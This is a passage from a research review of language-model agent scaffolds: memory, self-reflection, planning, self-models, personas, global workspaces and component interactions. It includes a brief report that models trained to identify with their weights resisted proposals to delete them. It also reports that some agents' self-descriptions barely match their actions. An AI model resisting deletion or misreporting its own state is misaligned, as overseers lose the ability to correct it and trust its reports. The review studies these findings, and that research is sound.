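Memory raised the average score by 2.16 points without self-reflection (from 51.67 to 53.83) and by 0.29 points with it (from 64.33 to 64.62). Self-reflection added 12.66 points without memory and 10.79 with it. Memory therefore helped more on average without self-reflection, although Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira conclude that it is most useful once self-reflection has stabilised the agent. The results on long tasks give their conclusion some support, because memory lowered the score there by 3.15 points on its own and made almost no difference alongside self-reflection.

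Even the 0.29-point gain is doubtful. The paper's scores for the 30 individual tasks average 64.73 for self-reflection alone, not 64.33, which would mean that adding memory lowered the score by 0.11 points. Either effect is tiny compared with the changes on individual tasks, which ranged from a loss of 22.75 points on identifying an animal's life stages to a gain of 17.77 on mixing paints.

The paper reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals, but its task scores can be used to estimate standard errors roughly. Across the 30 tasks, memory alone added 2.16 points with a standard error of about 2.1, so this gain could easily be due to chance. The gain from self-reflection is about four times its standard error.

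The memory module also gave the agent two advantages over the baseline. The researchers filled its store beforehand with records from 60 practice episodes. With a weaker store, the agent scored 51.47, slightly below the baseline. The module lets Swift retry after a failure, and calls to Swift rose from 40.8 to 60.9 per episode. A matched control would allow the same retries without the records.

### What the self-reflection consisted of

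Most of the self-reflection module's activity involved no language model. An always-on input validation filter compared each proposed action with the game's list of valid actions, repaired small mismatches and dropped what it couldn't repair. With self-reflection alone, the filter dropped about 20 actions per episode, mostly because they weren't on the list. The critic made only about 1.35 effective calls per episode.

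Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira infer from these logs that the filter produced most of the gain. This is plausible, but they always switched the filter and critic on and off together. Counting rejected actions doesn't measure how the rejections affected the score, and one good correction from the critic might raise the score more than 20 rejections. Testing the filter and the critic separately would show which one contributes more.

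In the experiment mentioned earlier, doubling the critic's limit from three calls to six lowered the score to 52.95, almost back to the baseline, even though the filter was still running. The filter therefore doesn't preserve the gain if the critic intervenes too often. But the drop is surprisingly large, given that the critic had averaged fewer than 1.5 calls under the three-call limit, and without repeated runs it is hard to know how much of the drop was chance.

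The better versions called the slow model less often, which may have helped because that model was weak. The slow model, Qwen2.5-7B, scores 12.6 percent on ScienceWorld as a plain agent on Microsoft's leaderboard. In 2023, Swift alone scored 78.68 on short tasks. The new baseline, which added Qwen2.5-7B as a planner, scored 57.74, and self-reflection raised this to 81.50. The comparison is only suggestive because the two projects' versions of Swift may differ. A stronger model would probably propose fewer invalid actions and gain less from the filter.

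### Separating planning from execution

SwiftSage divides the work between models of different sizes, but an agent can also separate planning from execution while using the same model for both. In *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, Sompalle (2026) compared three arrangements using GPT-4o. The first used one agent with a single context, the second split the planner from the executor but gave them a shared memory, and the third put the planner, executor and memory on separate servers. The tasks came from *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to test how well agents coordinate several tools. Sompalle also varied the number of distractors from 6 to 25.

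| Measure | Joined | Fully separated |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter accuracy (0–10) | 8.08 | 7.12 |
| Choice of tools (0–10) | 7.80 | 6.94 |
| Grounding in the evidence (0–10) | 7.49 | 7.37 |
| Awareness of dependencies (0–10) | 5.95 | 5.67 |
| Planning (0–10) | 4.77 | 4.63 |
| Time with 6 distractors | 71 seconds | 189 seconds |
| Time with 25 distractors | 231 seconds | 260 seconds |

The joined agent scored higher than the separated agent on all five quality measures, and the partly split agent led on none. Sompalle suggests that the joined agent benefits from seeing the full record of its own actions, which serves as a kind of reasoning. As distractors increased, the separated agent slowed by a factor of 1.38, compared with 3.24 for the joined agent. Sompalle presents this as the separated agent's advantage at scale, but it was still slower than the joined agent with 25 distractors. All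 three agents completed every task. With only 15 tasks per condition, the smaller differences in quality could be noise.

Using different models for the two roles may work better than using one model for both. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested web agents with every pairing of GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and mixed pairs generally did better. This is evidence for combining models with different strengths, but not necessarily a fast model with a slow one.

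*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled experiment on how often an agent should plan. Agents answered questions such as whether Google has more employees than the parent company of Instagram. One type chose each search after seeing the result of the last. The other planned all the searches in advance and replanned only if one failed. Over about 3,000 questions and four models, the researchers found no statistical evidence that planning step by step was more accurate, and it used two to three times as many tokens.

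This supports one part of SwiftSage's design, in which the agent carries out a list of actions and calls the slow model again when something goes wrong. The questions were well defined, though, and failed searches usually returned nothing, so failure was easy to detect. Otani and colleagues note that planning one step at a time may still be better when an agent has to explore or its surroundings change.

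A separate planner also adds another possible point of failure. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, point out that an agent may depart from a good plan or follow a bad one. In their system, the model declares one of four planning styles, and ordinary code passes the task to an executor built for that style. This greatly reduced departures from the declared plan, but choosing the right style for each task remained unsolved.

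### Reasoning effort within one model

SwiftSage needed two models partly because a language model in 2023 had no built-in setting for how long to reason. Developers can now choose among five levels of effort for a single model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes models that determine whether and how long to reason before responding. In Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort also includes how many files the model reads and how thoroughly it checks its work.

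More reasoning effort doesn't always improve results. On ScienceWorld, o3 scored 88.3 percent at low effort, 93.0 at medium and 93.1 at high. On ALFWorld, the household game, it scored 70.0 percent at low effort, 88.3 at medium and 81.7 at high. TALES includes only 12 ALFWorld games, however.

Something still has to choose the level, either the model itself or a small program beside it. *Ares* (2026) uses an external router that sets a model's effort to low, medium or high before each step. In *Think Fast and Slow* (2026), the model picks one of four levels of thinking at each step in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) instructs the model to pick, before it starts a task, the lowest level it expects to be enough. A model that misjudges a task as easy may not notice its mistake. SwiftSage's rules partly avoid this problem because they rely on signs that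 are easy to detect, such as five steps in a row without points.

A small trained model can still cost much less to run on repeated work, as the token counts in *KC-Agent* suggest. A division also makes sense when the environment keeps changing while the agent reasons. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes AgileThinker, which runs two threads in parallel. One plans across many steps. The other starts near the end of each step and uses whatever reasoning the planner has completed so far to produce an action in time. Giving the fast thread more time makes it more adaptable, but it must then start earlier, when it has less of the planner's reasoning to use.

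## Do self-models, workspaces, personalities and emotions change what an agent does?

Text about an agent's own state, character or past often changes what the agent says and sometimes which action it chooses, but there is much less evidence that it makes the agent better at its tasks. In the most detailed experiment, agents mostly followed whatever record was in the prompt, often even when it belonged to a different situation. Tests of personality and emotion components mainly measured how well an agent's answers fit a character, and the gains were small. A detailed design for a "global workspace" agent includes no experiment.

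### Four kinds of self-model

Researchers use "self-model" for at least four things, which reach the model in different ways.

| Kind | In the meeting example | How it affects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Record of its current state | "Tuesday at 3 is booked; Chloe has not been told" | The scaffold updates it after each action and adds it to the next prompt |
| Estimate of its own abilities | "I misread shared calendars one time in five" | Code can compare it with a threshold and, for instance, ask the user to confirm |
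| Described personality | "I am careful and polite" | A developer writes it once, and the scaffold repeats it in every prompt |
| Life story | "Last month I annoyed Ben by booking a Friday" | A developer invents it, or the scaffold retrieves it from memory |

One of the BDI agents described earlier is called "self-aware", but a label like that doesn't show which of these an agent has. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out that the underlying model is stateless, so any lasting identity depends on scaffolding such as memory, and that small changes to a prompt can disturb that identity.

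A self-model can make an agent talk differently, act differently or perform better. An agent whose prompt describes it as careful may write "let me double-check" without checking anything. If it starts checking a room's calendar before booking, its actions have changed, but its performance has improved only if fewer bookings fail as a result.

### Do actions follow the written state?

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tested whether an agent's choices depend on the written state that should determine them. The full agent had a self-state, a memory, a record of reasons and a veto record. In each trial, it chose one of six action codes. Option A was initially the right choice, and Jia then changed the situation.

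| Change | Correct action |
|---|---|
| None | Option A |
| The deciding reason now favours option B | Option B |
| An earlier commitment conflicts with the agent's first impulse | Recall the commitment |
| A hard constraint rules out the first impulse | Veto |
| A long-term commitment supports the original choice | Option A |
| An irrelevant cue appears | Option A |

The score for each component is the share of correct actions after the relevant change, minus the share of unnecessary changes after an irrelevant cue. These are the averages over seven sets of events, with 57,816 scored trials in total:

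| Version | Reason | Memory | Veto | Self-continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Without the reason record | −0.04 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without the veto record | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Without all four, sampling more randomly | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Removing either the reason record or the veto record eliminated the response that depended on it and left the others almost intact. The benchmark had no test in which only the self-state was removed, so something else may have caused self-continuity to fall from 0.99 to 0.18.

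These results are so clean perhaps partly because the model was following instructions. The prompt included a rule about the missing components, so the model may have behaved as it thought an agent without a veto should. The self-continuity scores support this explanation. Option A was correct in those trials, so an agent that ignored the cue would have scored close to 1, but the version without any of the four components abandoned option A in about four out of five of them. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because the same version almost never abandoned option A after an irrelevant cue. A missing record alone wouldn't cause it either, so something in the prompt must have.

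Jia's negative controls are more informative. They used four open-weight models, three scaffolds and 20 families of tasks.

| What the agent had instead of the full written state | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| No state fields | 55.0 points |
| The deciding information from a different event | 89.5 points |
| Only the usual frequency of each action | 59.3 points |
| Everything except the targeted component | 4.1 points |

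The ordinary ablation, shown in the last row, made little difference, probably because it left enough of the deciding information elsewhere in the prompt. When Jia removed that information more thoroughly from Qwen2.5-32B's prompt, accuracy fell from 99.8 to 3.7 percent. Accuracy depended on whether the information reached the model, not on which component supplied it.

In a further test, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max received only the deciding field and chose correctly every time, but the field contained the answer, such as a statement in a veto field that a hard constraint required the veto action. When the field came from a different event, GPT-5.4 mini still followed it in 95.8 percent of trials and Qwen3-Max in 53.3 percent. A short program that checked whether the field belonged to the current event cut both figures to 3.3 percent without another model call.

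A written state also makes the prompt longer. Jia matched prompt and output lengths exactly in one small run of 40 events with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model chose correctly for 36 events when given the deciding field and for 13 when given only the usual frequency of each action. Length can't explain that gap, but the model is very small, and Jia tried to match total tokens in larger runs but missed the preset limits.

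An agent's reports about itself may not match what it does. Jia scored how well the agents' reported self-state matched their actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.003 with GPT-5.4 mini and 1 with Qwen2.5-14B, so the match depends heavily on the model.

Jia also tested whether models that followed their written state more closely did better at useful work. Six models had to name the files that needed changing in 300 real software issues. A statistical model predicted which attempts would succeed, and adding how closely each model had followed its written state raised its AUC from 0.873 to 0.935. AUC is the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than an unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The measure therefore helps predict success, but doesn't necessarily cause it. A guard based on the same idea cut rule violations, such as naming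 files that don't exist, by 18.4 points, but raised the rate of finding a right file by only 1.2 points. In an exploratory test of whether two of the models could fix the issues, one attempt in 100 succeeded.

### Estimates of ability and self-monitoring

An agent's estimate of its own abilities helps only if it is roughly right and the agent acts on it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a model that had to predict which of three parts of a prompt, if removed, would most change its answer to an arithmetic puzzle. The model picked an instruction to report a smaller number than it had calculated, but it always ignored that instruction in practice. Removing the request to convert the answer into hours made far more difference, because the model then usually answered in minutes. A scaffold that relied on the model's prediction would have adjusted the wrong part of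 the prompt.

Older cognitive architectures gave self-monitoring direct control over behaviour. In MIDCA, for example, a second loop inspects the record of the agent's reasoning, diagnoses failures and changes the reasoning method, according to Fan and Lan. A fair test of such a monitor in a language model agent would include a condition that keeps the monitor's extra model calls but ignores its conclusions.

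Ablations of self-monitoring don't always separate it from other functions. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that continuously updates its representations of itself and of external objects. Removing both kinds of updating lowered PA, one of the paper's three measures of prediction over time, from 95.0 to 62.0 percent, the largest drop in the ablation. The experiment always removed the two together, so the loss of object updates alone could explain the whole drop.

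### Personality and the length-matched control

*PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) combines a personality description with a life story. Each agent gets a target from 0 to 100 for each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Its prompt adds a fitting background, covering education, life experience, social and economic position, and cultural tastes, and describes how the character behaves in eight settings, such as work, family and romance.

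The main test has the agent fill in a personality questionnaire with 120 items:

fit = 100 − average gap between target and measured traits

If the targets are 80, 20, 60, 40 and 60 and the questionnaire gives 70, 40, 60, 50 and 50, the gaps average 10 points and the fit is 90. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

| Version | Fit |
|---|---|
| Without PsyAgent | 71.25 |
| Full PsyAgent | 72.18 |
| One of the four background parts removed | 57.87 to 65.77 |
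| One of the eight settings removed | 62.32 to 68.37 |
| Background from a mismatched profile | 55.73 |

The full PsyAgent system scored less than a point above the baseline without it. Removing any one part lowered the score by 4 to 14 points, which makes every part look important but also put every reduced version below the baseline. The parts may depend on one another so much that an incomplete profile is worse than no profile. Meng and Chen report no confidence intervals for the removals and didn't test combinations, so the ranking of parts is uncertain.

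An agent can also score well on this measure without matching its assigned personality. Meng and Chen drew each target evenly from 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so an agent that came out at 50 on every trait would score 70 on average, while one that always came out at 100 would score 50. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B improved from 50.12 to 61.81 with PsyAgent, but it could have done so partly by giving less extreme answers. Its score on another measure, which compares the shape of the two profiles regardless of their overall level, fell slightly from 0.84 to 0.81.

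The mismatched background controls for prompt length. Its prompts were almost the same length as the full version's, so a shorter prompt can't explain the 16-point drop. However, as Meng and Chen acknowledge, the mismatched background may also have given the model cues that contradicted its target personality, so the control can't isolate the benefit of a fitting background. Neutral text of the same length, such as a description of a building, would avoid the contradiction.

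PsyAgent did slightly better on PersonaGym, a benchmark in which another language model grades how well an agent answers questions in character. Average scores rose by 0.01 to 0.08 for four models that started between 3.13 and 3.63. The largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained least, and its gain could easily be due to chance. Scores for avoiding toxic language rose for two models and fell for the other two. Both tests measure what an agent says about itself and what it says it would do, without giving it a task to carry out.

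The city simulation *CitySim* also used a persona module to give its agents different demographic and psychological traits. Removing it sharply lowered every human-likeness score. That is a good reason to use personas when simulating a varied population, but it doesn't apply to agents that don't need to resemble people, such as a meeting scheduler.

### When the description and the history disagree

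When a developer edits an agent's description, the agent may keep memories from before the edit. *Layered Mutability* (2026) tests this with GPT-4.1 mini. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and the edited one called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. After the agent built up memories under the edited description, the experimenter restored the original. The agent's answers stayed more decisive than at the start and matched the restored description poorly, as judged by GPT-4.1.

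The history therefore affected the answers more than the description did, at least in style. The agent may simply have copied its earlier replies, as the agents tested for goal drift seemed to do. None of the four conditions used memories built up under the original description, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having memories from the effect of their style.

A self-description can also change a model's stated choices when developers train it into the model. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained versions of five models on different ideas of what they are, such as their weights, one running instance or their model family. The training texts contained no preferences, intentions or actions, but 72 of 75 comparisons still moved in the predicted direction. Versions that identified with their weights rejected proposals to delete those weights 45 percentage points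 more often than the original models. Most versions also became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with, so the training didn't make them resist every change more. Because the experiment altered the models' weights, a sentence in a prompt might have a weaker effect or none.

### Emotion as a way to choose memories

*PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) uses emotion mainly to decide which memories an agent sees. The agent stores facts and emotional memories separately, and each emotional memory has a salience score from 0 to 1. The scaffold finds the 30 emotional memories closest in meaning to the situation, keeps the ten with the highest salience, and adds ten facts. A language model then combines these memories and facts with the agent's personality, relationships and current mood.

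In one scenario, a teacher called Sara finds an overdue electricity bill, and her partner Bob says it's no big deal. Sara has 36 emotional memories, including a winter power cut in her childhood (salience 0.98) and an anxious trip to a crowded supermarket (0.58). Before the test, the researchers marked ten of the 36 as critical to the conflict. The other two scenarios had the same structure.

| Version | Critical memories retrieved | Average human rating (1–5) |
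|---|---|---|
| Full PsychoAgent | 93.3% | 4.76 |
| Without the salience step | 50.0% | 4.62 |
| One combined store, without the salience step | 66.7% | 4.60 |

Every version received 20 memories, and the first two differed only in the salience step, so the comparison is well controlled. But the retrieval result is close to circular. In Sara's scenario, each critical memory has a preset salience of at least 0.82, and no other memory exceeds 0.78. Since 30 of the 36 memories pass the first filter, choosing the ten most salient is almost certain to find the critical ones. The result confirms that the sorting step works as designed, but not that an agent could judge for itself which memories matter.

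Five people rated 27 responses without knowing which version had produced them. After adjusting for differences in how the raters used the scale, Amanlou and colleagues found no significant difference in overall quality between the three versions (p = 0.121). With so few responses and nearly all the ratings close to the maximum, a real difference would have been hard to detect. They also point out that each prompt stated the conflict outright, so any version could give a sensible reply. They suggest hiding the trigger over several turns and then examining later behaviour, such as whether the agent repairs trust or sets boundaries.

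The ablation left the agent's mood and its conflict-aware controller in place, so it did not test the effect of either. In a separate three-day simulation, Sara's recorded stress rose from 3.0 to about 8.1 on a 0–10 scale. But this was a single story with no comparison version, and a language model proposed the mood changes.

### Global workspace agents

Bernard Baars's global workspace theory explains how many specialised mental processes can work together. Shang (2026) describes it through Baars's image of a theatre, in which working memory is the stage, attention is a spotlight that can light only a small part of it, and the specialised processes are the audience. These processes compete to put information in the spotlight. The winning information goes out to all of them, and any process that can use it responds and may compete in turn. For example, someone reading on a train might hear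 her station announced and at once remember her umbrella, close her book and stand up.

LIDA, an older cognitive architecture, implements this competition and broadcast in software. It also learns from the results what to admit to the workspace in future, a step that Fan and Lan find missing from a recent language model version. That version is Global Workspace Agents, which Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, builds from several prompts that run in a repeating cycle:

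1. An attention agent picks one to three things to recall and searches long-term memory for them.
2. A generator writes several candidate thoughts.
3. A critic scores each candidate from −5 to +5 and adds a short comment.
4. A "meta" agent chooses one candidate and decides whether to answer or keep thinking.
5. The scaffold adds the chosen thought to short-term memory, which the agents read in later cycles. If the answer is ready, a fifth agent puts it into words.

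Every cycle also includes a fixed first-person text, the "Core Self", which gives the agent a name, curiosity and a preference for honesty over agreement. The agent starts with an invented scene of itself sitting in a library in the evening. In the terms used above, the Core Self is a described personality and the scene is the beginning of a life story. Shang expects them to produce "subjective agency", but the model receives both as ordinary prompt text.

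Shang's design also tries to stop the agent from circling the same idea. It groups thoughts by meaning and calculates an entropy H, which is low when the thoughts fall into one group. It then sets the generator's temperature, which controls how random its output is:

temperature = base + α × exp(−βH)

With invented values of 0.7 for the base, 0.5 for α and 2 for β, the temperature is 1.2 when H is 0 and about 0.77 when H is 1. One weakness is that a new idea clearly belonging to a single group would also give a low H, because Shang's formula calculates H from the distances between the latest thought and each group. The agent would then become more random just as it stopped repeating itself.

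Shang reports no experiment, so there is no ablation to assess. A useful ablation would give a plain agent the same memories, "Core Self" and four or five model calls per cycle, but no competition or broadcast. Other developers have borrowed only part of the theory. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) uses competition and broadcast to monitor whether an agent's tools are working, and presents this as an engineering pattern, not a model of the mind.

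Experiments on much smaller systems show how to test a workspace and a self-model separately. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) builds small recurrent networks with neither component, only a workspace, only a self-model, or both. Even there the comparison is imperfect, because the experiment can't damage the workspace of a network that lacks one and adds noise to that network's internal state instead.

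Because global workspace theory is about consciousness, some authors ask whether agents built this way might be conscious. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rates agents as closer than bare models to having a global workspace, because a shared memory can feed their perception, planning and action modules. But a global workspace is one item on a checklist of structural features, and people who think consciousness requires a living body don't count it as evidence. Changes in behaviour don't settle the question either, and Jia explicitly makes no claim about human-like cognition. An ablation alone can't even show whether an agent's modules use what the workspace broadcasts. He and Wu (2026) point out in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that cutting the channel can't distinguish a module that uses a message from one that merely passes it on.

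## Do the gains add up, and do they last as models improve?

Combining components usually improves performance by less than the sum of their separate gains, and a small model can do worse with all of them than with one or two. On programming and machine learning work, the strong models of late 2026 gain little from added planning, search or teamwork, but they still benefit from tools, stored information and outside checks. On unfamiliar games, a task-specific scaffold still outperforms a general one.

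### All 32 combinations

The five components in Liu's 32-combination experiment were planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each was a block of 258 to 447 characters in the prompt. The memory block, for example, was an instruction to track confirmed facts and missing information, with no store for the model to search. The abstract lists "retrieval" instead of structured reasoning, but the prompts have no separate retrieval block. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, could take up to four steps per question.

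On HotpotQA, the model averaged 0.233 over ten runs with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, measured by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.023). On GSM8K, in a single run of 100 questions, the model solved 43 percent with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, 24 percent with all five components, and 22 percent with tools alone. Adding memory to the best set lowered the score by 1 point, and adding planning as well lowered it by another 18.

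Liu also calculated each component's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which a developer could add the five.

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The figures for tools are inflated because the tool block also contained the command for submitting an answer.

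A formula that adds up five separate effects accounts for 92 percent of the variation in the 32 HotpotQA scores, and Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently. But judging from the published scores, the presence or absence of tools alone accounts for about 86 percent, so the formula's fit is weak evidence that the other four effects add up. Among the prompts with tools, the effects clearly depended on one another. As mentioned earlier, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.067 when added to tools alone but raised it by 0.094 when added to tools, planning and reflection. None of the largest such reversals is statistically significant by itself once Liu corrects for the number of comparisons.

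In Liu's paper, adding reflection to tools raised accuracy on GSM8K from 22 to 33 percent, and adding structured reasoning raised it to 43. These scores contradict Liu's warning that a developer who adds one component at a time, stopping when the score falls, would get stuck at tools alone.

### Why components interfere

Liu suggests that components interfere with one another when they share a prompt. On HotpotQA, where the model has to find facts, the other instructions may interfere with the search. On GSM8K, planning and memory may weaken the effect of the instructions that help. A larger model may have enough capacity to follow them all. Each pattern comes from one model on one benchmark, and Liu says the mechanism remains unconfirmed.

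The experiment doesn't rule out prompt length as a cause. Prompts padded with meaningless text scored about 0.03, compared with 0.18 to 0.20 for prompts of the same length with real components. But 0.03 is roughly what the model scores without tools, so the padding seems to have replaced the tool instructions too. A better control would keep the tool instructions and replace the other four blocks with filler of the same length.

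The harm faded in larger models, as these HotpotQA scores from single runs show.

| Model | Tools only | Tools and reflection | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.284 | 0.212 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.369 | 0.441 | 0.372 |

Reflection hurt the 8B model and helped the 70B one, although the difference between the 70B model's best score and its score with the full set could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools only and 0.398 with everything.

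Liu emphasises that some smaller set matched or beat the full set in every setting. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best of up to 31 noisy scores will usually beat one other noisy score. The tasks were also only four steps long, which leaves little to plan or remember, so planning and memory might help more on a job that takes hours. However, the ScienceWorld ablation used longer tasks, and memory still added almost nothing once self-reflection was in place.

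### Planning in ordinary code

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, moved the components out of the prompt and into code. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) Their agent played a version of Battleship in which it had 40 shots to find 14 ship squares on an 8-by-8 grid, could ask up to 15 questions, and received some false information. They added four layers in turn:

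1. Belief tracking maintains 500 possible ship layouts and fires at the likeliest square.
2. Planning previews each possible shot or question and picks the one that should narrow down the layouts most.
3. Symbolic reflection tracks how wrong the agent's predictions have been. If confidence stays low, it switches to one of several preset adjustments.
4. Model revision lets a small language model write the adjustment.

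| Version | Turns with a model call | Questions per game | Games won (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | None | 0 | 50.0% |
| Planning added | None | 11.9 | 74.1% |
| Reflection installed but switched off | None | 8.0 | 57.4% |
| Reflection switched on | None | 8.0 | 55.6% |
| Model revision added | 4.3% | 8.9 | 53.7% |

Planning raised the win rate by 24.1 percentage points without using a language model. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, from 61.1 to 62.9 percent, although Jung and Son describe them as non-overlapping. A gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance. But planning was the first layer that could ask questions, so the gain combines better decisions with extra information. Testing a version that asked the same number of random questions would help separate the two effects.

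The win rate then fell by 16.7 points when the researchers installed the reflection layer with reflection switched off. Reflection itself can't have caused that drop, but the layer also came with different rules for asking questions. The agent won one fewer game when reflection was switched on, and one fewer again with model revision. Jung and Son argue that reflection had real effects that cancelled out, because it helped on some boards and hurt on others. With only three games per board, though, chance would produce some of that pattern.

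GPT-5 mini won 77.8 percent of games by choosing every move itself, with no belief tracker or planner, while GPT-5 nano won 29.6 percent. GPT-5 mini alone did about as well as the hand-written planner. The experiment didn't test the two together, so it can't show whether their gains add up. Battleship suits hand-written planning unusually well because its rules fit in a short program. It would be much harder to write code that predicts the effect of every email an assistant might send.

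### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores and costs of 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in different scaffolds. After they accounted for cost and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. One scaffold for scientific programming consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate, while one for GAIA helped some models and hurt others.

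These results depend on which scaffolds the leaderboard includes. The comparison uses one general scaffold as its baseline, and most of the alternatives were written for a single benchmark and may not work as well on others. The data also can't separate the effect of memory from the effects of tools or reflection. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay as important or become more so, but present this as a personal view.

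Starace tested the opposite prediction, that stronger models depend less on their scaffold. The experiment compared three scaffolds: ReAct, one that writes a whole plan before acting, and a team with a planner, an actor and a rater. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold for each Claude model, excluding attempts affected by a software fault.

| Model, from weakest to strongest | Easier GAIA questions | Harder GAIA questions |
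|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56 percent with ReAct and 84 percent with the team. ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of that gap. Counting the faulty attempts as failures also halves the gap, to 14 points. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have increased the scaffold's effect. The choice of scaffold changed GPT-5.5's score by no more than 6 points.

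A scaffold can also be too hard for a weak model to follow. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 22.6 percent when it had to plan everything first, 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. In *Humains-Junior*, Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) had a 3.8-billion-parameter model check claims against a document before answering. The instructions alone had no significant effect, but the instructions combined with training in how to follow them raised the model's score by 17.7 points.

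### Comparisons on late-2026 models

A difference in scores between two scaffolds may be partly due to noise or poor integration. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, mention a scaffold that scored 19.1 percent when minimally connected to a benchmark and 73.4 percent when fully connected. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three scaffolds on real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, and measured noise by rerunning identical set-ups.

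No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points averaged over four models (90 percent interval −0.9 to 1.2). Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code adds file tools, long instructions and automatic condensing of the history.

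Some pairings of scaffold and model did matter. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Costs differed between scaffolds by under 10 percent with some models and by a factor of three or four with another.

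All three scaffolds let the model run commands, so this study can't show what happens without that ability. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested the effect of this ability in machine learning competitions. In one version, the model wrote a script as text, and the scaffold ran it and returned any errors. In the other, the model could read files, run code and debug by itself. This direct access had the largest effect in the paper and greatly improved the results of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two strong open-weight models.

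Adding more scaffolding didn't help. Four strategies for searching through possible solutions performed about equally well. On a set of 14 competitions, GLM 5.2 earned a medal in 55.7 percent of attempts when it organised its own work in a single 24-hour session. The rate was 45.2 percent when it could delegate to helpers, 52.4 percent with three agents working in parallel, and 33.3 percent when those three could also message one another. On a larger set, the single session earned medals in 62.5 percent of attempts, compared with 47.1 percent for the best of four published scaffolds using the same model. The smaller Gemma 4 31B did better on average with one elaborate scaffold, though the difference may be due to chance.

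*SHarP* (2026) found that removing initial planning from one agent, or memory guidance from another, did not clearly reduce performance. It tested each agent on only 50 tasks, with one attempt at each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### One changed instruction and a specialised scaffold

The evidence from games with unknown rules is less one-sided. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, started with a general agent told to keep working until it had finished. A second version had to stop and report whenever it was unsure. Nobody read the report, but a script reminded the agent of its goal and told it to continue, again asking it to stop if it became unsure.

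This change raised average scores in all four comparisons on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games, and in seven of eight on AGI Maze. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, its effects ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below reflect both how many levels the agent completed and how few actions it took.

| Model and reasoning effort | Keep working | Stop and report | Stop and report, with scripted restarts | Specialised scaffold |
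|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The specialised scaffold sorted observations by level and attempt, required the agent to keep a written account of how the game worked, and restarted lost games automatically. It provided no extra game rules, and the general agent could have done all three things itself. That agent already had instructions to restart after losing, yet having a script restart the game recovered 34 to 60 percent of the gap.

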